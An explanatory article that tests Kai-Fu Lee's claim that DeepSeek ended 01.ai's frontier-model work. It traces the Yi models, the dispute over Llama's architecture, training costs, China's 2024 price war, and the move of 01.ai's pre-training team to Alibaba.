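# Kai-Fu Lee's argument that DeepSeek ended 01.ai's attempt to build frontier AI models

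## Kai-Fu Lee, 01.ai and the claim in brief

Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who once ran Google's business in China, founded 01.ai in Beijing in 2023 to rival OpenAI. In July 2026 he told Bloomberg that the company had stopped building AI models because of the "DeepSeek moment", the reaction in early 2025 to two cheap and capable models, V3 and R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Lee argued that after that, only a few companies with practically unlimited resources could still build models from scratch, according to Semafor's *Chinese startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO* (2026).

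Lee's explanation is puzzling, because DeepSeek's news was that training had become cheaper. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalls in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* that DeepSeek stunned its American competitors by claiming to have used much less computing power than they did. One would expect lower costs to draw in more firms, but Lee gave them as a reason to stop. According to The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*, he was also raising money at the time for a Hong Kong listing planned for 2027, so he had an interest in presenting the retreat as sound business.

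### Lee and the founding of 01.ai

Lee grew up in Taiwan and, from 1973, in the United States. He made his name in speech recognition with Sphinx, his doctoral project at Carnegie Mellon University. Finished in 1988, the program could recognize continuous speech over a large vocabulary without first adapting to the speaker. He spent six years at Apple, then went to Beijing in 1998 to set up the laboratory that became Microsoft Research Asia. Google hired him in 2005 to lead its Chinese business. Microsoft sued over the move, and the two companies settled that December. He left Google in September 2009 and within days announced Innovation Works, a $115 million fund for young technology companies that was later renamed Sinovation Ventures. By 2023 he had been a venture capitalist for longer than he had worked at Microsoft and Google combined. His 2026 claim is more an investor's argument about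 the return a developer can expect on its spending than an engineer's argument about what a small team can build.

Lee began assembling a team for 01.ai in March 2023 and the company started work in June, according to a Bloomberg report published by Caixin as *AI Pioneer Kai-Fu Lee Builds $1 Billion Startup in Eight Months* (2023). By July it had hired dozens of key people from Alibaba, Baidu, Google, Microsoft and other large firms. A funding round that autumn valued it at more than $1 billion. Alibaba's cloud-computing unit took part, and Liao (2023) names it as the leader of the round in *Kaifu Lee’s 01.AI Becomes Unicorn, Debuts ChatGPT-Like Model, Report Says*. Alibaba also supplied 01.ai with some of its Nvidia H100 chips, which companies then used to train leading models, as Rai (2024) reported in *China is still waiting for its ‘ChatGPT moment’*. Alibaba developed its own models too,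 and by November 2023 it had invested in at least three ventures in the field, according to the South China Morning Post's *China start-up 01.AI hits US$1 billion valuation*.

Lee told interviewers in late 2023 that 01.ai's next proprietary model should be able to compete with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, The Decoder reported. He expected the biggest business opportunity to be in consumer "super apps", and wanted to create a platform as big and varied as WeChat or Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. But money was tight from the beginning. Before the autumn round, 01.ai had run up debts of tens of millions of dollars on training and computing, Liao writes, and had overdrawn its account to stock up on Nvidia chips as the United States closed off exports to China. In May 2024 Lee said that the second part of a $250 million round would close within weeks and that he would look for more investors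 by the end of the year. Two years later, 宋 (2026) still described 01.ai as one of the few model companies that had raised little outside capital, in *对话李开复*, an interview for the Chinese business site Huxiu.

The press counted 01.ai among the "AI Tigers", a group of Chinese start-ups that had all passed a $1 billion valuation by early 2024 and that investors saw as the country's answer to OpenAI. The usual six are 01.ai, Zhipu (now Z.ai), Baichuan, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun, but some lists differ. The Next Web, for example, leaves out Baichuan and includes DeepSeek. The choice of list affects any test of Lee's claim, because he blames DeepSeek's success, and DeepSeek can hardly be an example of a start-up that DeepSeek put under pressure.

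### Pre-training, fine-tuning and open weights

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The larger of the two models that 01.ai released in November 2023 had 34 billion parameters.

Pre-training sets those numbers. Given the words "She put the kettle on the", a model with random parameters rates all possible next tokens about equally. The training software compares that guess with the word that followed in the original text, perhaps "stove", and shifts the parameters slightly so that "stove" would score higher next time. After trillions of such steps, the model can write grammatical prose and supply many facts, because both help it predict text. The computing needed grows roughly with the number of parameters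 multiplied by the amount of text, so doubling both takes about four times as much. Training from scratch means doing all this for a new model, starting from random numbers. Lee says most companies can no longer justify this work.

Fine-tuning means further training a model that has already been pre-trained. A bank might fine-tune a model on several thousand of its own letters to customers until the model's drafts follow the bank's tone and rules. This takes far less text and computing than the original developer needed. Tunguz, an investor who writes about software, cites the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which built a model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. 01.ai now works in the same way, with models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

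A company needs access to a model's weights, or parameters, to adapt it freely. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further, usually without paying the developer for each use. News reports often call such models "open-source", though many developers withhold the training data and part of the method. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to the models.

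A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the best performance available at the time, so the standard rises as models improve. In 2023 Lee measured 01.ai against GPT-4. In May 2024 he told Rai that when GPT-5 came, "we will be steps behind", and that 01.ai was concentrating on affordable AI. In November 2026 he estimated that Chinese open-weight models trailed those of the biggest American companies by six to twelve months.

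### What a model costs to develop

Reports on the cost of an AI model often confuse two figures. The final-run cost is the computing cost of the training run that produced the released model. The development cost is everything spent to get there, including failed runs, research, staff, data and computing capacity. A baker who says a prize-winning cake cost eight dollars in ingredients and electricity may be right, but that figure leaves out the failed cakes, the wages and the oven.

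For AI developers, the part left out is large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that final training runs used only a minority of the computing OpenAI bought for research and development in 2024. One company in one year is weak evidence, but Epoch AI found the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai after they disclosed their spending on research computing in January 2026 as part of their stock-market listings. Both companies are much smaller than OpenAI, work in a different country and have a different business model.

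Figures from Chinese companies suggest that a follower cannot avoid most of this expense by copying methods that the leaders have already tried. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. Large laboratories can also copy small ones just as easily, especially when the small ones publish their models.

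The distinction matters for Lee's puzzle because a cheaper final run reduces only part of the cost of developing a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer spends $100 million on a model, including $20 million on the final run. A new method that cuts the cost of that run by 90 per cent saves $18 million, and the developer still has to spend $82 million. The same method may also make experiments cheaper, since many of them are small training runs, and the saving would then be larger. A developer can also spend the saving on a larger model or more experiments, and has reason to do so if its competitors do.

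### How a developer earns the money back

Model developers earn money in several ways. Consumers pay monthly subscriptions for a chatbot or an assistant. Companies pay by the million tokens for access through an application programming interface, which lets their software send text to the model and receive an answer. A client may also pay for a licence to run a model on its own machines, or for a project to build a system around its own data.

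In May 2024 01.ai offered its model Yi-Large at $2.50 per million tokens of input and $12 per million tokens of output. Rai equated a million tokens with roughly 250 queries, or about 4,000 tokens for each query and its answer. If 3,000 of those are input and 1,000 are output, one exchange brings in just under two cents. At that rate, 01.ai would have needed about 500 million exchanges to take in $10 million, before paying for the computing that produced the answers.

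Such prices soon fall. In the comparison that Tunguz cites, Kimi K2.5, a far newer model, cost $0.60 per million input tokens by early 2026, less than a quarter of 01.ai's price two years earlier. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $5 in the same comparison, so customers do pay more for a leading model. But some prices may not cover costs. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) describes them as subsidies that developers will eventually have to withdraw.

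01.ai's other routes to income were no easier. Its consumer assistant, Wanzhi, was free when it launched in 2024. Lee said in the Huxiu interview that the big technology companies' hold on user traffic had been an obstacle for consumer products, and that many ordinary business projects in China were worth at most a few hundred thousand yuan (tens of thousands of dollars). A company would need many contracts of that size to pay for one model.

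A developer also can't rely on one good model for long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* argues that a fixed level of capability would hardly sustain a market advantage, since open models small enough for a personal computer match the frontier less than a year later. A company therefore has to keep improving its models or, as Lee chose to do, be better at something else, such as fitting them into a customer's systems.

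The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that each model earns back its own development cost, but that spending on the next, more expensive model pushes the company into loss. Suppose a model cost $100 million to develop and brings in $150 million after running costs. If its developer spends $300 million on the successor in the same year, the company loses $150 million that year. Investors may accept such losses as long as they expect growth to continue.

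Even this may be too favourable. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-5 and estimated its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running the model, at about 30 per cent. Software companies typically have margins of 60 to 80 per cent. An earlier version of the estimate was 48 per cent, but even on those figures, which Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPT-5 Margin* summarises, the model's four months in service were too short for OpenAI to recover what it had spent on developing it. The estimate relies on press reports and an educated guess about OpenAI's finances, so the general conclusion is more reliable than the exact figures.

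Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training, against revenue of about $4.5 billion, according to figures that Epoch AI drew from press reports. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* shows that MiniMax and Z.ai also spent two to three times their revenue, and that all three companies spent more on computing than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined. A developer with little outside capital could not run such deficits for long, regardless of what DeepSeek did.

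### Three questions about Lee's account

Like any other developer, 01.ai could use cheaper training methods. For Lee's economic argument to hold, DeepSeek's success must therefore have harmed 01.ai by more than those methods saved it, for instance by lowering the prices that customers would pay for a smaller firm's model.

The dates leave room for doubt about whether DeepSeek ended 01.ai's attempt to build frontier models. On 7 January 2025, before DeepSeek released R1, Lee was already answering questions about staff changes, a restructuring and rumours that 01.ai had given up training large models, in an interview KrASIA published as *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*.

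If Lee is right that only companies with almost unlimited money could go on, most of the other Tigers should have stopped too. Moonshot kept releasing models, and by October 2026 it had reached a valuation of $50 billion, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026). That weakens Lee's claim if Moonshot got there as a start-up much like 01.ai, but supports it if it shows how much money a developer now has to raise.

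## 2023 to October 2024: 01.ai trains its own models

By October 2024, three months before DeepSeek released R1, 01.ai had already trained a leading model for a little over $3 million and was selling access to it at a small fraction of what it had charged in May.

### Yi-34B

01.ai released its first two models, Yi-6B and Yi-34B, in early November 2023, five months after it started work. They have 6 billion and 34 billion parameters. The company pre-trained both from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, according to its technical report, *Yi* (2024).

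01.ai gave its larger model 34 billion parameters so that people could run it on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, so a model of that size takes up 68 gigabytes. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits reduces that to 17 gigabytes, which fits on the card, and 01.ai found that performance hardly dropped. The company estimated that about one trillion tokens of text would be the most efficient amount for the computing it used, but it trained the model on three times as many to make up for its modest size. That made training more expensive, but a smaller model costs less every time someone uses it.

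The design was a standard transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models. It was dense, meaning it used every parameter to process every token. 01.ai put its effort into the data instead. Its filters removed garbled pages, duplicates and most advertising, on the principle that three trillion carefully chosen tokens were better than ten trillion rough ones. For fine-tuning, it used fewer than 10,000 example dialogues, and its engineers checked every one.

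TMTPost's *AI Pioneer Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI Unveils Open Source Model* (2023) described Yi-34B as a world leader in various benchmark tests. 01.ai was more modest in its technical report, which put the model close to GPT-3.5, the model that had powered ChatGPT at its launch a year earlier. Yi-34B was a strong open-weight model but not a frontier model, because GPT-4 had been out since March 2023. 01.ai first released the weights under its own licence, then switched in March 2024 to Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, according to *Yi (01.AI)*, a reference page on systems-analysis.ru.

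### The dispute over Llama

Within days of the release, a developer named Hartford, posting as ehartford on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, pointed out that Yi had exactly the same architecture as Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. The only difference he saw was that 01.ai had renamed two tensors, the blocks of numbers that store a model's weights. He thanked the team for an excellent model and asked it to restore the usual names so that software written for Llama would also work with Yi.

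In China this grew into an accusation that 01.ai had relabeled Meta's Llama model as its own. The accusers confused a model's architecture with its weights. The architecture specifies how many layers the network has and which calculations each layer performs. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations, and finding them takes nearly all the computing. If 01.ai had started from Llama's weights, Yi would have been an adapted model, and Lee could hardly say that 01.ai had given up training from scratch.

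01.ai reused Llama's design. *Yi* states that the company's code was based on Llama's implementation and lists a few changes. For example, 01.ai used grouped-query attention, a memory-saving method, in both its models, whereas Meta had used it only in the largest Llama 2. But the weights, training data and tokenizer were new. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, had a vocabulary twice the size of Llama's.

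The New York Times revived the charge in February 2024, when it wrote that Lee's start-up had built on Meta's technology. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, replied that the newspaper had misread the Hugging Face discussion. Meta had not invented the main components of Llama 2. Google researchers had published two of them, and Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, had published another. Meta had also not released its training data or training code, so 01.ai had to assemble a dataset and build its own training systems. EleutherAI was sympathetic to 01.ai because it had run into the same naming problems with its own early models, but its technical points are easy to check.

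01.ai's first answer was evasive: it told Chinese media that Yi drew on the industry's best public results and on the proven structure of GPT, TechNode (2023) reported. Richard Lin, its open-source director, then apologized on Hugging Face, saying the team had renamed parts of the code during experiments and forgotten to change them back. He promised to restore Llama's names. The company denied trying to hide the model's origins, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*. Hartford told the newspaper that developers share architectures all the time.

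Some commenters also argued that Yi fell under Meta's licence, which covers Llama's code as well as its weights. Wang Tiezhen, who ran Hugging Face's Asia-Pacific work at the time, rejected this in DeepTech's *对话前Hugging Face王铁震* (2026). He said that Hugging Face had written its own version of the Llama code without looking at Meta's, and that 01.ai had used this version, which carried an Apache licence. Wang was not neutral, because he had helped 01.ai with publicity, but a Hugging Face developer had made the same point in the original discussion. Wang did criticise 01.ai for not mentioning Llama in its first description of the model. This was a mistake of attribution, and Yi-34B still counts as a model trained from scratch.

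### Economy as a strategy

Lee wanted 01.ai to spend less than its rivals. At a conference in Hong Kong in March 2024, he warned that a "reckoning" was coming for AI companies that failed to make a profit, according to *Leading China VC Kai-Fu Lee warns an investor reckoning is coming* (Hetzner, 2024). He said investors would soon ask about revenue, growth and when companies would break even. He also said too many start-ups belonged to researchers who cared only about making a great model, and "that science fair phase needs to end".

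Lee argued that Google, his former employer, had lost its lead to OpenAI by supporting too many competing research ideas, and that a start-up with such a culture would soon run out of money. He praised Huawei, which had picked one little-known advance in coding theory, put nearly all its effort into commercializing it, and overtaken larger Western suppliers of mobile networks. 01.ai would likewise choose its experiments carefully and save on GPUs, the chips used for training.

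01.ai organized itself around the same aim. It started with three teams, for training models, for infrastructure (the systems that run the chips) and for applications, and later merged their work. Merging the work lets an infrastructure team tune the chips for an upcoming model and an applications team report which abilities customers use. In May 2024 Lee said that 01.ai had fewer than 100 people working on models and infrastructure, compared with about 1,000 at OpenAI and 2,000 on Google's team. He also said it had about 5 per cent of those companies' computing power.

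This was a plan to follow closely at low cost. It also meant that ten months before the DeepSeek moment, Lee was already judging model development by whether it would make money.

### Yi-Large and the price war of May 2024

01.ai announced Yi-Large on 13 May 2024. *AI expert's large model beats OpenAI's GPT-4* (Cheng, 2024) reports that it had more than 100 billion parameters, about three times as many as Yi-34B, though the article mistakenly calls them tokens. Yi-Large was a transformer like Yi-34B, but 01.ai published no comparable account of its training data. The company also kept the weights private for the first time and sold access to the model instead.

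A week later Yi-Large came seventh among 44 models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In Chinese it tied for first place with OpenAI's new GPT-4o. Lee was excited enough to hold an online press briefing, and the Chinese-language site Wenxuecity reposted a transcript. He put 01.ai about six months behind the leaders, because Yi-Large beat every model on the list released before the previous November. He said he couldn't be sure 01.ai was first in China, since only three Chinese developers had taken part.

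The journalists also asked about prices, because a price war had broken out that month. DeepSeek usually gets the credit for starting it, with the low price of its V2 model in early May. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, then offered its Doubao model at 0.8 yuan per million tokens. On 21 May Alibaba, one of 01.ai's main investors, cut the price of its Qwen-Long model by 97 per cent, from 20 yuan per million tokens to 0.5 (Wallstreetcn, *Alibaba Cloud triggers a fierce battle*, 2024). Baidu joined in too (Lim, *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up*, 2024). 01.ai's Yi-Large cost $2.50 per million tokens of input, or about 18 yuan, which was some 36 times Alibaba's new price.

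The price cuts had two causes, according to the Chinese magazine Digital Economy (2024). Models had become much cheaper to run, and Baidu, for example, had reduced its running costs to 1 per cent of their earlier level. The companies were also subsidising prices to attract users and collect their data, as Chinese internet firms had done with taxi rides and food deliveries. A start-up could lower its running costs by improving its engineering, but it needed money from another business to subsidise prices, and 01.ai had no such business.

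Lee refused to match the price cuts. He compared them to the methods of ofo, a bicycle-sharing company that had used up its investors' money on cheap rides, and said 01.ai would not measure itself against loss-making prices. "We are Tesla", he told the journalists, adding that Tesla did not need to cut its prices just because other cars were cheaper. He said that if Chinese competitors would rather lose everything than let someone else win, 01.ai would sell abroad. He did expect the cost of running models to fall about tenfold a year, and welcomed that.

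He rejected work for Chinese companies just as firmly. A trial might bring in a few hundred thousand yuan and a contract a few million, he said, but each would lose money. As an investor, he had seen too many AI firms depend on such deals. For the time being, 01.ai would look for business customers overseas, who were willing to pay more.

### The trillion-parameter model

When Lee announced Yi-Large, he also said that 01.ai had begun training a successor, Yi-XLarge. Pandaily reported that Yi-XLarge would have a trillion parameters, although the article's headline, *01.AI Releases A Trillion Parameter Closed-Source Large Model ‘Yi-Large’*, wrongly gives that size to Yi-Large. Yi-XLarge was also 01.ai's first mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. KrASIA reported that it was already outperforming Yi-Large early in its training. Cheng (2024)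 reported in *Artificial intelligence firm claims advances in sight* that Lee expected it to challenge GPT-5. Yet his admission to Rai that 01.ai would trail GPT-5 appeared the same week.

Huang Wenhao, who led model training, told the journalists on the May call that 01.ai would always pursue larger models because it believed in scaling laws. These laws describe how models improve in a regular way as developers add parameters, data and computing. Each further improvement takes a larger increase in these inputs than the last, so a scaling law can hold while the return on spending falls.

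After releasing Yi-Large, 01.ai reportedly projected the gains from a trillion-parameter model, judged that they would not justify the cost, and dropped its plan to build one, according to datayuan in *AI教父也反思?*. This account is not established fact, because the article cites only unnamed media reports and datayuan wrote it after 01.ai had changed course, when such a story would have suited the company.

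The economics are plausible, though. A mixture-of-experts model needs less computing, but the operator still has to keep the whole model in memory. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes. That requires at least 25 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, compared with three for a model of 100 billion parameters. During a price war, 01.ai would have struggled to charge enough to cover that cost. If the report is accurate, 01.ai gave up on its largest model at least half a year before R1, for reasons unrelated to R1.

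### Yi-Lightning

01.ai launched its next flagship, Yi-Lightning, on 16 October 2024. It was also a mixture-of-experts model, and it was built for speed. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) explains the model's design but omits its parameter count and the amount of training text. 01.ai did not release the weights, and customers used the model through the company's developer platform.

In such a model, a small component called a router sends each token to a few "experts", which are separate blocks of parameters. 01.ai divided its experts into smaller units and used more of them for each token, which allows more combinations. It credited this idea to Dai and colleagues at DeepSeek. 01.ai was therefore already using methods published by DeepSeek to make its models cheaper before the DeepSeek moment.

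A router can easily come to favour a few experts and leave the rest idle, which wastes chips. Developers counter this during training with a penalty proportional to N × Σ fᵢPᵢ, where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives that expert. With two experts that share the work equally, the expression equals 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1. If one expert gets everything, it equals 2. 01.ai found that balancing every expert limited the model's performance, so it mainly balanced small groups of experts.

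Yi-Lightning also used less memory. While a language model generates text, it stores intermediate results for all the text so far, which takes a lot of memory when documents are long. In Yi-Lightning, three out of every four layers used only nearby text, and the remaining layers shared part of their stored results. Together these changes cut the memory needed by up to 82.8 per cent.

For training data, 01.ai combined web pages collected up to early 2024 with books, academic papers, code and question-and-answer pairs, and it raised the share of mathematics and code. The fine-tuning set grew from fewer than 10,000 examples for Yi-34B to 1.6 million, many of them generated by other models.

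Yi-Lightning entered Chatbot Arena in sixth place, tied with a version of Grok-2 from Elon Musk's xAI. Lee announced that it had overtaken OpenAI's May version of GPT-4o, and concluded that 01.ai was only five months behind. Yi-Lightning led by just two points, 1287 to 1285, which on the site's scale means that voters would prefer it about 50.3 per cent of the time. Still, matching OpenAI's May flagship was a remarkable result for a company with 2,000 chips.

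Yi-Lightning did less well on tests with fixed answers. It scored 83.5 on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 90.5 for GPT-4o. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B beat it on HumanEval, on the mathematics test MATH (82.7 to 76.4) and on a test of following instructions. Yi-Lightning beat Qwen on difficult science questions and on four tests in which GPT-4o judged the answers. 01.ai attributed the gap to its focus on what users like, and questioned how useful such tests were. By October 2024, customers could already download Qwen2.5-72B's weights for free from Alibaba, which was one of 01.ai's investors.

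That helps explain the price 01.ai charged, 0.99 yuan (about 14 cents) per million tokens. Lee insisted that this left a small profit, so by his account he had kept his promise not to sell at a loss. But it was close to the prices he had refused to match in May. 01.ai now needed about 18 billion exchanges with users to take in $10 million, compared with 500 million at Yi-Large's rates.

### What the $3 million paid for

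At the launch of Yi-Lightning, Lee said that pre-training the model had taken 2,000 GPUs and a month and a half, and had cost a little over $3 million, according to TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024). In the same conversation he said that a "production run" cost 01.ai three to four million dollars, so the Yi-Lightning figure is the cost of the final run.

The arithmetic also suggests that the $3 million covers only the chips used in the training run. Running 2,000 chips for 45 days takes 2.16 million chip-hours, so $3 million works out to about $1.40 per chip-hour. That is a believable price for the use of a chip, but it leaves nothing for other expenses, such as the experiments 01.ai ran to choose its data mixture, the people who rated answers for fine-tuning, and the pay of the 44 team members listed in the technical report.

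The figure also excludes the cost of buying the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company trained GPT-4 rival with just 2,000 GPUs* objected that Lee's numbers were inconsistent, because 2,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $6 million. The correct total is $60 million, but the objection fails even with that total, because a training run uses only six weeks of a chip's working life.

Lee often compared his $3 million with the $80 million to $100 million that he said GPT-4 had cost. The comparison favors 01.ai, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 nineteen months earlier and the industry had learned from it since. The figure matters for Lee's later argument because 01.ai already knew that a small team could train a good model for a few million dollars when DeepSeek published a similarly low training cost for V3 that December.

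In October, responding to rumours that several of the AI Tigers had given up pre-training, Lee said that 01.ai "will never abandon pre-training". He thought all six Tigers had enough funding, and that neither money nor chips would be a problem for those with the talent and the will. But he expected fewer companies to train their own models in future because of the relatively high cost. He also doubted that 01.ai could close the remaining gap with 2,000 GPUs while others used 100,000, and thought that staying about six months behind was already a good result.

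### Lee in December 2024

Lee spoke at a conference on 7 December 2024, days before 01.ai reassigned its training teams, many of them to Alibaba. Sun (2024) published the conversation as *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee*. Lee said that scaling laws still held but had become less efficient, because the supply of good text was growing slowly and very large groups of chips lost more and more time passing data to one another. He said that going from one GPU to two might give the performance of 1.95, but going from 100,000 to 200,000 might add very little.

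01.ai had therefore told its researchers not to attempt overly ambitious experiments towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). It wanted to make the fastest and cheapest models instead. Lee compared this to Apple and Microsoft backing personal computers while IBM built large business machines.

He gave no sign that 01.ai was about to stop training large models. He said that more pre-training would still bring progress, and that 01.ai was among the few Chinese companies with good early results in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He also defended closed models against free ones, arguing that companies that tried to adapt an open-weight model themselves would nearly always do worse than if they paid a model developer to help. He quoted the American saying "you get what you pay for". Within months, 01.ai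 was selling companies help with adapting DeepSeek's free models.

Lee was asked what the biggest challenge would be for an independent developer over the next two years. He said companies like his had to prove that their revenue could keep growing and that they would one day break even. He did not name chips or DeepSeek.

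## December 2024 and January 2025: the pre-training team goes to Alibaba

In mid-December 2024, days after that conference, 01.ai told its pre-training and infrastructure teams that it was reassigning them. By the end of the month, the pre-training staff had job offers from Tongyi, the Alibaba division that builds the Qwen models, and the infrastructure staff were moving to Alibaba Cloud. Lee gave these dates in the January interview that KrASIA translated from 36Kr, a Chinese technology news site.

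36Kr had also published a harsher account. According to TechNode's (2025) summary, 01.ai laid off both teams entirely, including its staff in Silicon Valley, and Alibaba then offered them jobs. It is unclear whether anyone could choose to stay. Lee told the Chinese publication LatePost that those who wanted to work on the largest models would join Alibaba. When 36Kr asked him whether the staff had a choice, he declined to go into details.

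### The rumour of a sale

On 2 January 2025 Alibaba Cloud and 01.ai announced a joint laboratory for industrial AI models. Four days later a rumour spread online that 01.ai had sold both teams to Alibaba, and some versions added that the company was breaking up or had sold its GPUs. Lee denied it on WeChat that evening. But Wu and Lu (2025), reporting his denial for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, cited people close to the matter who said the two companies had agreed on a price for a team of about 60 pre-training staff. The deal would exclude 01.ai's other businesses.

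Lee gave his account to 36Kr and LatePost the next day. In the LatePost interview, which Wallstreetcn republished as *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025), he confirmed that people from both teams would become Alibaba employees, as rumoured. LatePost reported that most of them would go. Lee said that Alibaba was not buying the company's assets. When LatePost asked whether Alibaba was paying anything in return for the staff, he would not disclose the details, and it is still unclear whether it paid.

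Lee was firmer about the GPUs, telling 36Kr that 01.ai trained its models on rented cloud capacity and so had no chips to sell. That is hard to reconcile with Liao's report that the company had overdrawn its account in 2023 to stock up on Nvidia chips. If Lee was right, renting made the retreat easier, because a company can stop renting chips it no longer needs without having to find a buyer or another use for them.

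Alibaba had its own reasons to want the staff. According to Wu and Lu's sources, Alibaba Cloud had lost several people from its pre-training team and was looking for someone to lead its AI work.

### The joint laboratory

Alibaba was to run the laboratory and train very large models there, and 01.ai would use them to improve smaller ones. Lee called the large models "teacher models". He said they were too slow and expensive for most customers but could pass on much of their ability to the smaller ones.

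The usual method is distillation. A developer gives the large model many questions, collects its answers, and trains a smaller model to reproduce them. The smaller model performs better than if it had been trained on ordinary text alone, and is still cheap to run.

Lee said that a teacher model could label training examples and write new ones. He said that a model of Yi-Lightning's type stopped improving after a certain amount of data, and that text from a stronger model could take it past that point. He inferred that Anthropic was already keeping its largest model, Opus, to train its mid-sized one, Sonnet, because it had released new versions of Sonnet and its small model, Haiku, but not of Opus. He also compared 01.ai to the maker of a phone app, who doesn't need to build another Android first.

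The plan's weak point was that Alibaba could distil small models from the same teacher. It already published Qwen models in many sizes, and LatePost asked why 01.ai should keep training its own. Lee answered that no company should cling to pre-training once its results were no better than open models, but that no open model could yet replace Yi-Lightning for cost and performance. This was debatable even then. Qwen2.5-72B had beaten Yi-Lightning on programming and mathematics, though Lee could still point to Yi-Lightning's speed and its higher scores with human voters. He said 01.ai would make "pragmatic choices" if open models did replace Yi-Lightning one day.

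### What 01.ai gave up and what it kept

01.ai gave up very large models. Lee told LatePost that between May and June 2024 he had decided against Yi-XLarge, the planned trillion-parameter model, because even Yi-Large was neither fast nor cheap. This confirms the main point of datayuan's account and means he dropped the model within weeks of announcing it. He also set aside the goal of artificial general intelligence for the time being. He said that pursuing it took ample or even unlimited resources, and that 01.ai first had to earn some.

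01.ai kept pre-training models, but Lee told 36Kr that none would be larger than Yi-Lightning. He did not want models as small as three or four billion parameters either, because they were too weak for many uses. A successor, Yi-Lightning-V2, was already in development. Small training and infrastructure teams stayed at 01.ai to fit models to applications, and Gu Xuemei, a co-founder, was in charge of model training. Outsiders could not check whether 01.ai kept to the size limit, because it had never published Yi-Lightning's parameter count.

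In October 2024, Lee had promised that 01.ai would "never abandon pre-training". The January plan was consistent with the wording of that promise. But he told LatePost that the company had seen by the third quarter of 2024 that it needed to change course, and he told 36Kr that the talks with Alibaba had gone on for some time. He therefore probably already expected to give up part of the work when he made the promise, and he did not mention that at the time.

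### The reasons Lee gave

Lee's first reason, which he had also given at the December conference, was that larger models were bringing smaller returns. This time he added that going from 100,000 chips to a million might give the value of only 300,000, which would more than triple the cost of each unit of progress. These numbers were an illustration, and Lee cited no experiment for them.

He gave this different weight in different interviews. He told LatePost that it had taken only a year to go from believing in scaling laws to doubting them. He told 36Kr that the decision did not come from doubts about scaling laws, and that very large models still had immense potential. The two statements are consistent if he thought bigger models would keep improving, but by too little to justify the cost for a company of 01.ai's size.

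The second reason was money. Lee said that only large technology companies could afford to build the biggest models, since Chinese start-ups had limited access to chips and raised far less than American ones. A company that spent $500 million a year would immediately face hard questions, even if it had raised more than $1 billion. LatePost noted that ByteDance reportedly planned to invest $7 billion in AI models in 2025, more than all the leading Chinese model start-ups had raised together.

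For a company of 01.ai's size, Lee spoke of spending $200 million to $300 million a year on 5,000 to 10,000 chips. That is much more than his Yi-Lightning figures imply: at their rate of $1.40 per chip-hour, running 10,000 chips all year would cost about $123 million. He may have had more expensive chips in mind or included other expenses. But even $123 million was nearly nine times what 01.ai had earned in 2024, and Lee thought investors would reject a company whose losses were five or ten times its revenue.

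His third reason was that 01.ai had to show it could earn money. He said that earlier AI companies such as SenseTime, which makes facial-recognition software, had six to eight years before investors asked whether their accounts were fit for a stock-market listing. Model developers spent money faster and would face that question sooner. He wanted 01.ai to treat GPUs as an ordinary business expense, like office computers or travel, and to know what return each purchase would bring. In October he had been confident that the six Tigers could afford pre-training, but he was referring to the cost of individual final training runs.

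DeepSeek was not among the reasons. Neither Lee nor the interviewer mentions it in KrASIA's edited version of the 36Kr conversation. LatePost brought it up when asking whether any Chinese company had a large enough technical lead to put off worrying about revenue. Lee replied that DeepSeek was doing very well and had strengths similar to 01.ai's, because both offered good performance for the price, but he thought it too early to say whether it had such a lead. When LatePost remarked that the change of direction seemed sudden, he said that it had no sudden cause and that 01.ai had not been forced into it. DeepSeek released V3 in late December, after 01.ai had told its staff of the transfer, and R1 later in January, so neither model can have caused it.

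### The end of pre-training

01.ai's limit on model size, set at that of Yi-Lightning, lasted ten weeks at most. On 21 February 2025 TechNode (2025), again summarising 36Kr, still reported that 01.ai was moving from very large models to lightweight ones. On 17 March the company launched WanZhi, a platform that helps businesses run DeepSeek's models, as Lv (2025) reported in *China's 01.AI Unveils Enterprise LLM Platform for Businesses Seeking to Use DeepSeek*. That month Lee told the South China Morning Post that 01.ai no longer trained its own language models and relied entirely on DeepSeek's, according to The Decoder's *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman "probably not sleeping well"*.

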